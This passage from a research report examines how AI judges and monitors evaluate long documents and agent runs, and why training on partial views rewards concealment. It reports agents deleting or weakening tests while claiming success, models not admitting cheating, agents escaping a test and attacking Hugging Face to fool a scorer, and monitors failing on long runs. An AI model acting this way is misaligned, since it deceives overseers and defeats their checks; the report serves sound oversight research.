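The left side is the total for the two consistent reports, and the right side is the total for the two contradictory ones. So a judge that adds or averages chapter scores cannot, on average, score consistent reports higher than contradictory ones, however capable it is.

The developer could have the judge compare chapters in pairs. Ten chapters make 45 pairs, which is manageable, but a report split into 50 chunks makes 1,225. At a false alarm rate of 2% per pair, the judge would raise about 25 false flags on a 50-chunk report with no conflicts. It takes less computation to have the judge list the figures and assumptions in each chunk and then compare the lists, but this finds only conflicts between items the judge listed.

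Giving one judge the whole report lets it see both chapters, but it still has to connect them. Chen and colleagues, who built LongJudgeBench, list consistency between sections as one of the demands that make judging long documents different. In one of their collections, which has 640 research reports, seven judges without written criteria matched the experts' preferences in 35% to 51% of comparisons, counting ties as a separate verdict. Those preferences concern general quality, so the figures don't show how often the judges missed a contradiction.

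### Showing everything but asking about one sentence

A developer can also show the judge the whole document and narrow only the question. *Same evaluation, more tokens* (Domhan and Zhu, 2025) tested this on machine translation. The judges were GPT-4o and two Claude 3.5 models, all from 2024. Each judge read a source text and its translation, then listed the errors, giving each a category and a severity. The severities determined the translation's score.

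The data came from a 2024 competition in which people had already marked the errors in translations from English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese. Domhan and Zhu presented the same material at three lengths. Short segments averaged 103 tokens (including the source text), whole documents 507, and random groups of five documents 2,713. Joining segments doesn't change the errors in them, so a judge unaffected by length would find the same total at each length.

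The judges found fewer errors as the texts grew longer. GPT-4o and the smaller Claude model also ranked translation systems less like humans did on longer texts. The texts were all far shorter than the judges' context windows, so truncation was not the cause.

The judges may have detected some errors without listing them. In the English-German data, the larger Claude model wrote about 300 tokens when it judged a whole document, but about 1,000 in total when it judged the segments separately. Domhan and Zhu suggest that models are unused to writing long replies, and point out that 99% of replies in a large collection of chats were under 516 tokens. Giving the judge five worked examples about as long as the test text barely increased the number of errors it found.

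The paper's main fix, focus sentence prompting, shows the judge the full source and the full translation but asks it to assess one sentence of the translation at a time, until it has covered them all. The number of errors the judge reported became much more stable across text lengths, especially for GPT-4o, and on long texts those errors matched the human annotations better. However, the judge receives the document again for each sentence, so a report of 1,000 sentences and 25,000 tokens would require 25 million tokens of input, although providers can store the repeated part and process it more cheaply.

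Domhan and Zhu also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 43,307 annotated examples at all three lengths. The fine-tuned judge found a similar number of errors at each length and ranked systems well, even though two of the three translation directions in the test were not in its training data. On shorter texts, it listed fewer errors than the other methods, so finding more errors does not always make a ranking more accurate.

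The paper recommends fine-tuning where possible because focus sentence prompting cannot penalise the omission of an entire sentence. Each prompt focuses on a sentence in the translation, so a missing sentence is never the focus. Going through the source sentences as well might fix this. Similarly, an evaluator judging a report could go through the user's requirements and look for where the report meets each one.

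In the water report, a judge asked about a sentence in Chapter 9 would also see Chapter 2, so it could notice the conflict. Domhan and Zhu did not test how well their judges find inconsistencies across a document. Their longest texts are also a poor guide to this, because each was made of five unrelated documents.

### Checking claim by claim

Fact checkers often use much smaller pieces. *FActScore* (2023) splits an answer into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and checks each fact against a source of knowledge. For an answer y with a set of facts A, the score is

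f(y) = (number of facts in A that the source supports) / (number of facts in A).

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists three assumptions behind this score. Whether the source supports a fact must be beyond dispute, every fact must matter equally, and information in the source must not conflict or overlap. With equal weighting, one dangerous dose among 1,000 otherwise correct claims lowers the score from 100% to 99.9%. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking veterinary answers, weights verdicts by risk instead.

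The score also ignores missing information, so a policy can raise it by writing fewer facts. *HalluLens* (2025) describes a later benchmark, LongFact, that looks up facts with a search engine. It also rewards an answer for containing about as many supported facts as people prefer. This discourages very short answers, but it doesn't check whether an answer includes the most important facts.

Splitting an output into claims can distort them, although hand checks have found few serious cases. In *VetScore*, a check of 120 passages found problems with 11, including five with slight shifts in meaning. Correcting them changed the scores by only 0.006 on average over the whole sample. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers compared 410 extracted claims with the original answers. One claim misstated its answer, and 13 made no sense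 without the surrounding text.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits sentences only when they seem complex. Its program identifies the entities in a sentence and the factual links between them. If short chains of links connect all the entities, a model checks the sentence as a whole. Otherwise, it checks each link separately, with the full sentence still in view. If the model refutes any link, the program judges the sentence false. This is the one-flag rule again, but a sentence has few links, so false alarms have less chance to accumulate. If no link is refuted but some remain uncertain, the program rewrites the uncertain ones as fuller claims and searches for more evidence. The method had the best average score across five underlying models.

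The water report would score 100% on a claim-by-claim check if the checker accepted both forecasts as sources, because every claim matches its source and the method assumes that sources never conflict.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, measured a similar weakness. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, split each into events, and had a model retell the events in a misleading order. In their example, a man is violent towards a woman, who leaves him and later goes out with someone else. In the reordered version, the outing comes first and seems to have provoked the violence.

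One experiment measured how often an evaluator scored a correct summary above a reordered one, where guessing gives 50%. FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini, ranked the correct summary higher 50.5% of the time. Three methods that checked one sentence at a time did so between 51.6% and 56.6% of the time. GPT-4o-mini did so 64.2% of the time when it judged the whole summary at once.

Zheng and colleagues then added a step that compares the order of events in the summary with their order in the source. This raised the claim-by-claim result to 65.3%, about the same as judging the whole summary at once. But the added step checks only the order of events, which is what they had altered, so it would not detect two conflicting population forecasts.

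### Carrying a memory from chunk to chunk

A judge that reads the chunks in order can keep notes. In the CodeArts team's method, called STITCH, the judge receives chunk Bₖ and the memory mₖ₋₁ from the previous chunk. It returns descriptions and scores for the sub-tasks in the chunk, Sₖ, and an updated memory:

(Sₖ, mₖ) = f(Bₖ, mₖ₋₁).

A final step reads all the descriptions and scores, then judges the run as a whole, for example on whether the agent followed a coherent strategy or got stuck in a loop.

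The team used STITCH to select training data for coding agents. A model with 30 billion parameters trained on this data solved 43.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, compared with 34.4% when it was trained on data from a standard selection method. This is only indirect evidence for the memory, because STITCH also uses a separate statistical filter to discard weak runs.

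Whether the judge catches the conflict in the water report depends on what its memory contains when it reaches Chapter 9. It writes its notes on Chapter 2 before it has read anything showing that the population forecast will matter. The notes would reveal the conflict if they recorded that the existing reservoir is large enough, but not if they recorded only that the chapter was well argued.

Yang and Jin tested running updates on novels averaging 121,000 tokens. Their judge revised its ratings after each chapter, using its earlier ratings and a summary of the story so far. They compared this with averaging separate chapter scores and with judging a summary of the novel that included character descriptions and excerpts. The table shows Kendall's tau between each method's ratings and the average reader ratings on Goodreads, a book review site.

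| Method | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole novel at once | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| Average of chapter scores | 0.152 | 0.151 |
| Running update | 0.109 | 0.116 |
| Summary of the novel | 0.134 | 0.144 |

All the correlations are weak. Even at 0.152, the judge puts only about 58% of pairs of novels in the same order as readers do. With the 150 novels tested, ratings unrelated to quality would produce correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.055, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. The figures for whole novels also come from only the novels short enough to fit in the context window.

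The running update did worse than both averaging and summaries for all six models tested. This is somewhat stronger evidence, although all six rated the same novels. Yang and Jin suggest that the judge had too much to do at each step and that inconsistencies built up over many updates. Readers' ratings reflect general quality, so this test favours averaging and provides little evidence about how well each method finds a single contradiction.

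### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI researchers used summaries to help people judge work they had no time to check. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, although it could read only 2,048 tokens at once. A program split each book into about 200 passages, preferably at chapter breaks or blank lines. The model summarised each passage, using earlier summaries as context, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and continued until it had one summary of the book.

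Raters compared summaries at each level, and their choices were used to train a reward model. They judged each summary only against the text the summarizing model had been given, which at higher levels was a set of summaries. Wu and colleagues estimate that having people read the whole book would have cost over 50 times more for each piece of training data.

The drawback was that a higher-level summary could get full marks while faithfully repeating a mistake from a lower-level one. To test the finished system, Wu and colleagues had people read 40 new books in full and rate the final summaries. These ratings were significantly lower than the ratings for any individual step. The researchers attribute this to errors accumulating from level to level, and suggest that letting raters consult the original text might have helped.

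Some mistakes came from missing context. When the model saw only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, it reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also warn that summaries can lose themes that build up through small details, such as growing resentment between two characters. Each detail may be too minor to include in a chapter summary, even though the theme matters to the book.

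Repeated summarising makes such losses more likely. If each round keeps a given detail 90% of the time, the detail survives four rounds 66% of the time. The final summary of the water report can show the conflict only if both forecasts survive, which happens 43% of the time if their chances are independent.

How the summary is built also affects what it keeps. *BooookScore* (2023), a study of book summaries, found that merging separate summaries gave more coherent results, while updating one running summary could preserve more detail. A judge looking for contradictions may need the detail more than the coherence.

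### Monitoring computer use

Summaries can also reveal harm that no single chunk shows. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic monitors customers who have its models operate computers. In one example, a user asks the model to click a button on a website. This could be a test of the website or part of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A judge that reads one request at a time cannot tell which, but hundreds of similar requests from the same user make fraud much more likely.

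The system condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred tokens covering the user's intent and any real-world effects. It then combines hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report on that user's activity. The report assigns a level of harm and cites representative interactions. If a human reviewer agrees that the report indicates possible misuse, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. A separate model writes the summaries, unlike when a judge relies on an agent's own final reply.

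Anthropic staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and rated 96% as accurate enough, and 98% as complete enough, to decide whether the interaction was harmful. At those rates, for a user with 300 interactions, about 12 summaries would not be accurate enough and about six would not be complete enough. These inadequate summaries matter little for detecting a click farm, whose pattern appears in nearly all the interactions, but one could hide a single harmful act. The ratings also concern misuse by customers, and "Updated the test suite" might be accurate and complete enough for that purpose while hiding the fault in the invoicing run.

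Sumers and colleagues found the reports on users harder to validate. Reviewers read each report first, then read the interactions behind it if the report seemed to indicate misuse. This works well for catching false alarms but poorly for discovering harm that the report left out.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, tested the same approach on agents that had been told to do harmful things, such as disabling a firewall or stealing passwords. Their ordinary monitor assessed the run at every step and labelled it malicious if it flagged any step. Monitors based on Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could see the user's instruction and the agent's reasoning, caught 77% and 75% of 52 malicious tasks given to a Claude 4 Sonnet agent. Summarising the steps and then judging the combined report improved detection by up to 13%, or about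 five to seven of the 52 tasks, and the newer monitor gained more.

The runs were limited to 15 steps by default, so fitting them into the context window was probably not why the summaries helped. Tian and colleagues suggest that the combined report showed patterns that individual actions did not. For instance, copying a folder of pictures is normal as part of a backup but harmful as preparation for stealing them. Tian and colleagues did not test a monitor that read the complete run once at the end, which might have had the same benefit without the risk of losing details.

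Every task in this test was malicious, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. This favoured the step-by-step monitor, since extra flags could only help it, but judging from summaries still worked better. The test gives no false alarm rate for either method, so it doesn't show which would work better in ordinary use, where most runs are harmless.

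## Judging long runs by AI agents

Most of the text in an agent's trajectory is tool output, such as web pages, file contents, test results and logs, which nobody wrote to help a judge. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses faults in a large cloud platform. A few of its tool calls, such as log queries, return very large outputs. Its other steps are short, but one of them can decide whether a run went well.

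Error messages do not reliably mark that step. Agents often recover from a failed call by trying again, and a serious mistake may produce no error. In one run that Phan and colleagues examine, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order. The agent's request succeeded, but it cancelled everything because the shop's system could cancel only whole orders.

The final reply is the easiest part of a long run to read, but the agent under evaluation wrote it. In a real coding session described in Zhang's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then listed "Integration Tests Converted" among its achievements. Asking the agent directly is not much more reliable. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute asked models whether they had done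 anything prohibited during its cybersecurity tests. Models that had tried to cheat did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

### What evaluators receive

Judging a run from only the user's request and the final reply is one of the least compute-intensive methods. Mohammadi notes that developers often rely on it to decide whether an agent handled a case well.

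A program can instead check the end state, whatever the agent left behind. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes two benchmarks that do this. τ-bench, which tests customer-support agents, compares the final database with the correct one and checks whether the agent gave the customer the required information, such as a price. DA-Code, which tests data-science agents, runs the agent's code and compares the resulting tables and charts with the expected ones.

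An end-state check does not depend on the agent's account, but it can miss how the agent reached the result. A refund of the right amount leaves the same database whether or not the agent checked the customer's eligibility. Mohammadi cites studies in which such checks passed τ-bench runs that had broken the procedure. The outcome also depends on which check is used. In the invoicing run, the tests the agent weakened would pass, but the original tests would fail. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes a 35-billion-parameter agent model, recommends adding the grading files only after the agent has stopped, so that it cannot alter them.

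When an agent operates a browser, the judge may see only a screenshot of the last page. A confirmation page can show that a purchase went through, but not that the agent dismissed a security warning five pages earlier.

Some judges see the log only up to a certain point. Pisupati and colleagues had judges assess each step using only that step and the ones before it, as a monitor would have to do while the agent was still working. Experienced data scientists then reviewed the flagged errors. They agreed with the strongest judge on the location of roughly 88% of the errors it flagged and accepted its explanation for about 65%. They reviewed only runs with at least one flag, so the study does not measure how many errors the judges missed. Even with the flags, the reviewers needed about 20 minutes for a τ-bench run and 30 for a DA-Code run.

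Other judges receive the whole log in reduced form, either shortened by a program or summarized, as in Anthropic's monitoring of computer use. The unedited log gives the fullest view. The developers of the Occamy model audit complete trajectories for cheating rather than relying on the reward or the final answer alone. They confirm a case only when they can link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation, and they leave cases with missing evidence to human reviewers. A few judges can also inspect the agent's environment, which a later section covers.

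### Paired discrimination

Mohammadi's support-desk experiment used 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, each made by planting one fault in a clean run. The judge that saw only the reply had a recall of 34% to 76% on faults that left the reply unchanged. A developer who saw only that recall might conclude that the judge was finding about half of these faults.

Paired discrimination corrects for this. Let F(y) be 1 if the judge flags run y and 0 if it passes it. For n faulty runs yᵢ with clean originals yᵢ⁰,

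Δ = (1/n) Σᵢ [F(yᵢ) − F(yᵢ⁰)].

Δ is the flag rate on the faulty runs minus the flag rate on their clean originals. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags both equally often. If the runs consist of such pairs, balanced accuracy is ½ + ½Δ, so the limit that the judge's view places on balanced accuracy also limits Δ. Among faults that left the reply unchanged, Δ was 0 for every fault type.

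Recall differed between fault types because the judge flagged some kinds of reply more often than others, even when they contained no fault. Among the clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee and 10 of 16 cases where the order had already been refunded, but none of the other 50. The two fault types that can occur only when a refund is due had the highest recall, 74% and 76%, because the judge was flagging refunds in general rather than detecting wrong amounts.

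Sorting the faults by their consequences did not solve the problem. The judge flagged 84% of faults that led to the wrong refund or escalation and 45% of those that did not, but these rates were only 0.39 and 0.05 higher than those for the clean originals. The judge's remaining ability to tell faulty runs from clean ones came entirely from the two types of fault that changed the reply.

Recall can also change when detection does not. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge on a newer version of the model-serving software, its recall on the reply-unchanged faults fell to between 20% and 26%, but Δ was still 0. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters, which received every step, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, with a recall of 99% and a Δ of −0.01.

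### What the judge is asked to check

The judge that saw only the reply and the more successful judge that saw every step used the same 14-billion-parameter model, but their instructions also differed. Mohammadi tested all four combinations of view and instruction to find out which made the difference. The table shows Δ for the 200 faults that left the reply unchanged.

| View | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
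|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | 0 | about 0 |
| Every step | +0.69 | +1.00 |

Neither instruction helped when the judge could not see the agent's steps. Once the steps were included, even a judge told to assess only the reply flagged all 100 refunds that the agent had made without an eligibility check or for the wrong amount. It missed more of the less conspicuous faults, flagging 32 of 50 runs in which the agent looked up the policy for an invented product code, and 6 of 50 in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy.

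Giving the judge the full log did not ensure that it checked the reply against the evidence. In 50 runs, the planted fault was a false promise at the end of an otherwise correct reply. The judge told to check each step flagged all eight promises of a voucher but only one of the 42 other promises. In one run, the agent said it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the log. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%. A developer could use a separate judge to compare each claim in the reply with the log, though Mohammadi did not test this.

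The judge's perfect record on faults that left the reply unchanged may not carry over to real agents. Mohammadi also had the 14-billion-parameter model handle 60 support cases itself. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 of them, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The judge that saw every step flagged only 6 of these, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that sounded like a resolution. The judge that saw only the reply flagged 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker passed, while the judge that saw every step flagged 4 of those runs. Thirteen faults are too few to rank the judges, and the checker could not detect two of the six types of fault. Still, seeing the full log helps less when the fault shows in the reply.

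### Shortening a log to a fixed budget

Phan and colleagues' system, LiteTrajEval, shortens each log to 50,000 characters, or about 12,500 tokens, so that a judge can process it in one call at a predictable cost. Beforehand, a language model uses the outputs of past runs to write rules for recognising signs of trouble. For each new run, a program applies these rules to label every step "ok", "warning" or "error". It then rewrites bulky tool results in a more compact format and replaces repeated text with a reference to the earlier copy.

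If the log is still too long, the program divides the remaining space according to the labels. A step whose output has length ℓ keeps at least

min(ℓ, M)

characters, where the minimum M is smallest for "ok" steps and largest for errors. The program shortens the longest outputs of the "ok" steps first. It moves on to warnings, and then to errors, only if that does not free enough space. If every output has reached its minimum and the log is still over the limit, the program truncates it.

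To shorten a single output, the program picks passages one at a time. It chooses the passage u with the highest value of

λ·sim(u, a) − (1 − λ)·max sim(u, v),

where sim measures how similar two texts are, a is the task and the step's input, v ranges over the passages already chosen, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The selection therefore favours text that is relevant to the task and does not repeat what the program has already kept. It could drop evidence of a harmful side effect that has little to do with the task.

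Phan and colleagues tested the system on 73 failed runs in which people had marked the failures. Of these, 44 came from Magentic-One, a system of cooperating agents, and 29 from the retail part of τ-bench. They counted a run as detected if the judge named at least one faulty step. They counted a failure in a detected run as located if the judge named a step within three steps of it. The table compares LiteTrajEval, using GPT-5-mini as its judge, with the labelling rules alone and with AgentRx, a method that makes several model calls per run.

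| Method | Magentic-One: runs detected | Failures located | τ-bench retail: runs detected | Failures located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 25 of 44 | 48% | 9 of 29 | 55% |
| AgentRx | 43 of 44 | 45% | 25 of 29 | 59% |
| LiteTrajEval | 43 of 44 | 83% | 26 of 29 | 82% |

LiteTrajEval located many more failures than AgentRx, at about a sixth of the cost. It also identified the cancelled order in the garden-hose case, where the rules had found no error. But every run in the test had failed, so the results give no false alarm rate, and a judge that always named some step would have detected every failure. Naming extra steps also carried no penalty, so it could only raise the share of failures located.

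The test shows little about how much evidence the shortening removes. The retail logs averaged about 36,000 characters, so a typical one fit within the budget without being shortened. The Magentic-One logs averaged about 83,000, and the longest had 361,000. Phan and colleagues did not give the same judge the full logs for comparison.

The invoicing run would be a much harder case. At four characters per token, its log has about eight million characters, and a budget of 50,000 characters would leave only 50 for each step. The labels would not protect the evidence either, because the rules look for failures and the agent had hidden one. The tests passed after the agent weakened the test, so the rules would probably label those steps "ok" and the program would shorten their outputs first.

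### Monitors that fail only on long runs

A judge that does well on short runs may do badly on long ones, and its short-run scores may not predict this. Xu tested this with the data-leak task, using leaks that cannot be detected from a single transcript. Xu therefore ran each request twice, changing the other customers' data the second time, and gave the monitor both transcripts. Under an added rule, the monitor was to block the exchange if the assistant's stated value had changed, because the value must then have come from another customer.

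On two-line exchanges, seven models averaged 90.0% balanced accuracy with this method. Xu then placed the value in the middle of longer agent sessions, which had 2 to 64 turns and included tool calls and results. Five of the seven models stayed about level or improved by up to 9 points. The other two, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points, falling from nearly perfect on short sessions to barely better than chance on long ones. The average of all seven declined smoothly with length, although no individual model did.

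Monitors that received only one transcript averaged between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length, as they should with no evidence to judge from. The two declines therefore reflect a failure to use information the monitors had. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, but newer models also have this problem. *Classifier context rot* found that leading models from earlier in 2026 missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first. A developer would need to test each monitor on runs as long as those it will judge.

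### How institutes and laboratories read transcripts

Evaluators combine AI judges with human review. AISI uses a language model to read each run, including the agent's reasoning where it is available, and to label both the whole run and individual actions. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating it misses by testing it on cases people had already identified. This test is imperfect because it includes only cheating that somebody noticed. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds. Staff also review transcripts by hand before publishing results about a model's capabilities.

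Zhang, of the research organisation Transluce, used AI judges to read 8,600 real coding sessions. Each judge followed a written rubric that defined the behaviour to look for, explained how to decide whether it was present and gave worked examples. The judges also marked cases as borderline or severe. In a public collection of sessions, 1.8% contained severe overselling, such as false claims that work was finished, and in 1.9% the agent severely weakened monitoring or review without permission. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%. Zhang designed the rubrics mainly to avoid false alarms among severe cases, so the judges may have missed some severe cases.

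*Inspect Scout*, an open-source program that Meridian Labs built with AISI, can split transcripts that are too long for a model's context window and compare an AI judge's verdicts with human labels. NIST, the US standards agency, contributed to a joint paper with AISI that recommends designing and validating such judges in repeated rounds.

An incident in July 2026 tested these methods on a much larger scale. OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them took part in attacks on Hugging Face to try to fool the test's scorer. Semafor reports that three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. At Brysbaert's average reading speed, three people reading eight hours a day for six days could not together finish three transcripts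 of a million tokens each.

The investigators therefore depended on AI judges. METR (2026), the research nonprofit that led the work, estimates that it used about $400,000 in AI model credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, although some of that paid for experiments. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that there was too much material to understand what had happened without relying heavily on AI tools. The models that read the transcripts were about as capable as the agents under investigation. Greenblatt concluded that good methods for overseeing large groups of agents do not yet exist.

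### How often there is something to find

The value of a judge also depends on how often agents misbehave. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. A judge that checked only whether space had been freed would have passed the run.

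Suppose a judge catches 90% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. In 10,000 runs by an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time, it would flag 72 cheating runs and 198 honest ones, and miss 8. Only 27% of its flags would be correct. With an agent that cheats 62.8% of the time, 99% of the flags would be correct, but the judge would miss 628 cheating runs. Mohammadi's best judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but with so few runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. For an agent that rarely cheats, a developer would need thousands of clean runs to find out whether most of the judge's flags are correct.

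## Why training on a partial view rewards neglect and concealment

When a developer trains a policy on a judge's scores, the parts of its outputs that the judge doesn't see may get worse. The argument that they will has four premises:

1. The score depends only on the view.
2. Quality in the unseen part is costly, because it takes effort that could improve the view or because honest work would make the view look worse.
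3. The policy can change the quality of the view and of the unseen part separately.
4. Training moves the policy towards outputs that score higher.

Premise 1, the rule about equal views, holds as long as the evaluator has no other source of facts. The other three premises depend on the task, the policy and the training method.

Suppose a judge scores a coding agent only on its final reply. The agent could neglect the rest of the work, for example by no longer testing unusual invoices. It could hide a fault, as the invoicing agent does when it weakens a test instead of reporting that a calculation is still wrong. Or it could write a more confident reply about the same work. Neglect helps the agent only if effort is scarce. Hiding a fault or sounding more confident can help even when effort is unlimited, because a visible fault or a hesitant reply lowers the score.

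### Dividing effort between two halves

Suppose a policy has 10 units of effort to divide between the two halves of a report, and each half is worth the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split is 5/5, which gives a true value of √5 + √5 = 4.47. If the evaluator reads and scores only the first half, the highest-scoring split is 10/0. Compared with 5/5, this split raises the score by 41%, from 2.24 to 3.16, and lowers the true value by 29%, from 4.47 to 3.16.

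Most of the loss in true value comes late, as the last units of effort are moved. Moving the first unit raises the score by 9.5% and lowers the true value by only 0.5%. Moving the last unit, from 9/1 to 10/0, raises the score by 5% and lowers the remaining true value by 21%. A developer who stops training early may therefore get a better-looking report with little loss of true value.

Economists studied this problem in employment long before language models. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides effort t among several tasks at a personal cost C(t). The employer cannot observe the effort itself, only signals μ(t) blurred by noise, and pays a wage that rises with the signals at rates α. The worker then chooses t to maximise

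αᵀμ(t) − C(t).

If a worker minds only the total effort, not how it is divided among tasks, higher pay for one task draws effort away from the others. For example, critics of paying teachers by their students' test scores argued that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving students answers to a statewide test, which raises scores without improving the teaching.

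Holmström and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of some tasks. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on any other task that competes with it for the worker's time. For AI training, this suggests that a developer should train less strongly on a score that covers only part of the output. The comparison is loose, since a policy has no wage or private cost of effort. Its effort is scarce only when its tokens, steps or time are limited. Without such a limit, neglecting the part the evaluator can't see frees up nothing for the rest of the output.

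*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws a similar comparison with contracts, which can rarely cover every eventuality, and suggests that AI researchers should design for rewards that are bound to be incomplete. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the harm an incomplete reward can do. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, but the machine's goal includes only some of them. They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the goal is at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the machine could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the goal includes.

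The harm depends on how low the missing attribute can fall. In the effort example, the unseen half is at worst worthless, but an agent can delete files or corrupt a database. A second theorem covers such cases, assuming that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. If a missing attribute can also fall far enough, pursuing the incomplete goal eventually pushes overall value below any given level. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a recommender system optimises ad revenue and the quality of engagement. Overall value rises at first, then falls as the system sacrifices content diversity and community well-being.

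Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that coverage shrinks as agents gain tools. They assume that each tool adds at least one aspect of quality, such as whether the agent used it correctly. A share α of the pairs of tools adds another, such as whether the agent passed the output of one correctly to the other. With T tools, the number of aspects is then at least

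T + αT(T − 1)/2.

If α is 10% and an evaluator checks one aspect per tool, it covers at most 69% of the aspects with 10 tools and 17% with 100 tools. This assumes that each aspect takes extra resources to check, which is realistic for checks that engineers write by hand, but less so for an AI judge that reads the whole trajectory and can assess many aspects at once.

### What RLHF maximises when raters see only part

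The effort example assumes that the evaluator ignores the unseen half. A real evaluator usually guesses at it, and Lang and colleagues analyse what training does with those guesses. In their model, the rater sees only the observation O(s) of a run s and averages the true worth G under a belief B. The resulting score is the observed return,

G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)).

The rater prefers run s to run s′ with probability σ(β[G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′)]), where a larger β means more consistent choices. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything, so with unlimited comparisons it learns G_obs, up to a constant, instead of G. The developer wants a policy π with a high average true return, J(π), but the training maximises its average observed return, J_obs(π).

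The rater can be wrong in either direction. For each run, the overestimation and underestimation errors are

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

Let Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) be their averages over the runs of policy π, and let π* be a policy with the highest true return. Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to π*:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π*) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π*). It looks better than the best policy, and raters overestimate it more.
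- A policy shows overjustification if Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π*) and J(π) < J(π*). Raters underestimate it less than the best policy, but it does worse work.

A PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour a week could overjustify by spending the whole hour describing last week's work. The advisor would be better informed, but they would have no time left to plan the next steps.

Neither definition refers to intentions, so deceptive inflation also covers neglect. If the evaluator in the effort example always assumes the unseen half is worth √5, it judges the 5/5 report correctly and overestimates the 10/0 report by 2.24. The policy that produced the 10/0 report therefore shows deceptive inflation, although it hid nothing.

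The main theorem (Theorem 4.5) assumes that the same run always produces the same observation. Let π_obs be a policy that maximises J_obs but not J, and let π* maximise J but not J_obs. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof needs one identity. For every run, E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G, because at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

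Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Going from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side goes up. The left-hand side must go up too, so Ē⁺ has risen, Ē⁻ has fallen, or both. A rise in Ē⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in Ē⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

The theorem describes the form a failure takes but doesn't predict how often failures occur. If the best policy also looks best to raters, training can find it. The theorem assumes that raters' beliefs about a given observation stay fixed as the policy changes, and that training reaches the true maximum of J_obs. It doesn't cover an evaluator that checks random parts of the output, because the same run can then produce different observations. The result extends to DPO.

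Overestimation alone is not a sign of failure. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which raters overestimate the best available policy, and others in which they underestimate a policy that is still not the best. In another of their examples, no rule for choosing between observations leads to the best policy, because the best action looks the same as a worse one. *RLHS* (2025) attributes such failures more generally to any significant uncertainty in the rater, including uncertainty about the future. For instance, a rater who scores advice before anyone has followed it has to guess how it will turn out.

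### Hiding errors and writing long logs

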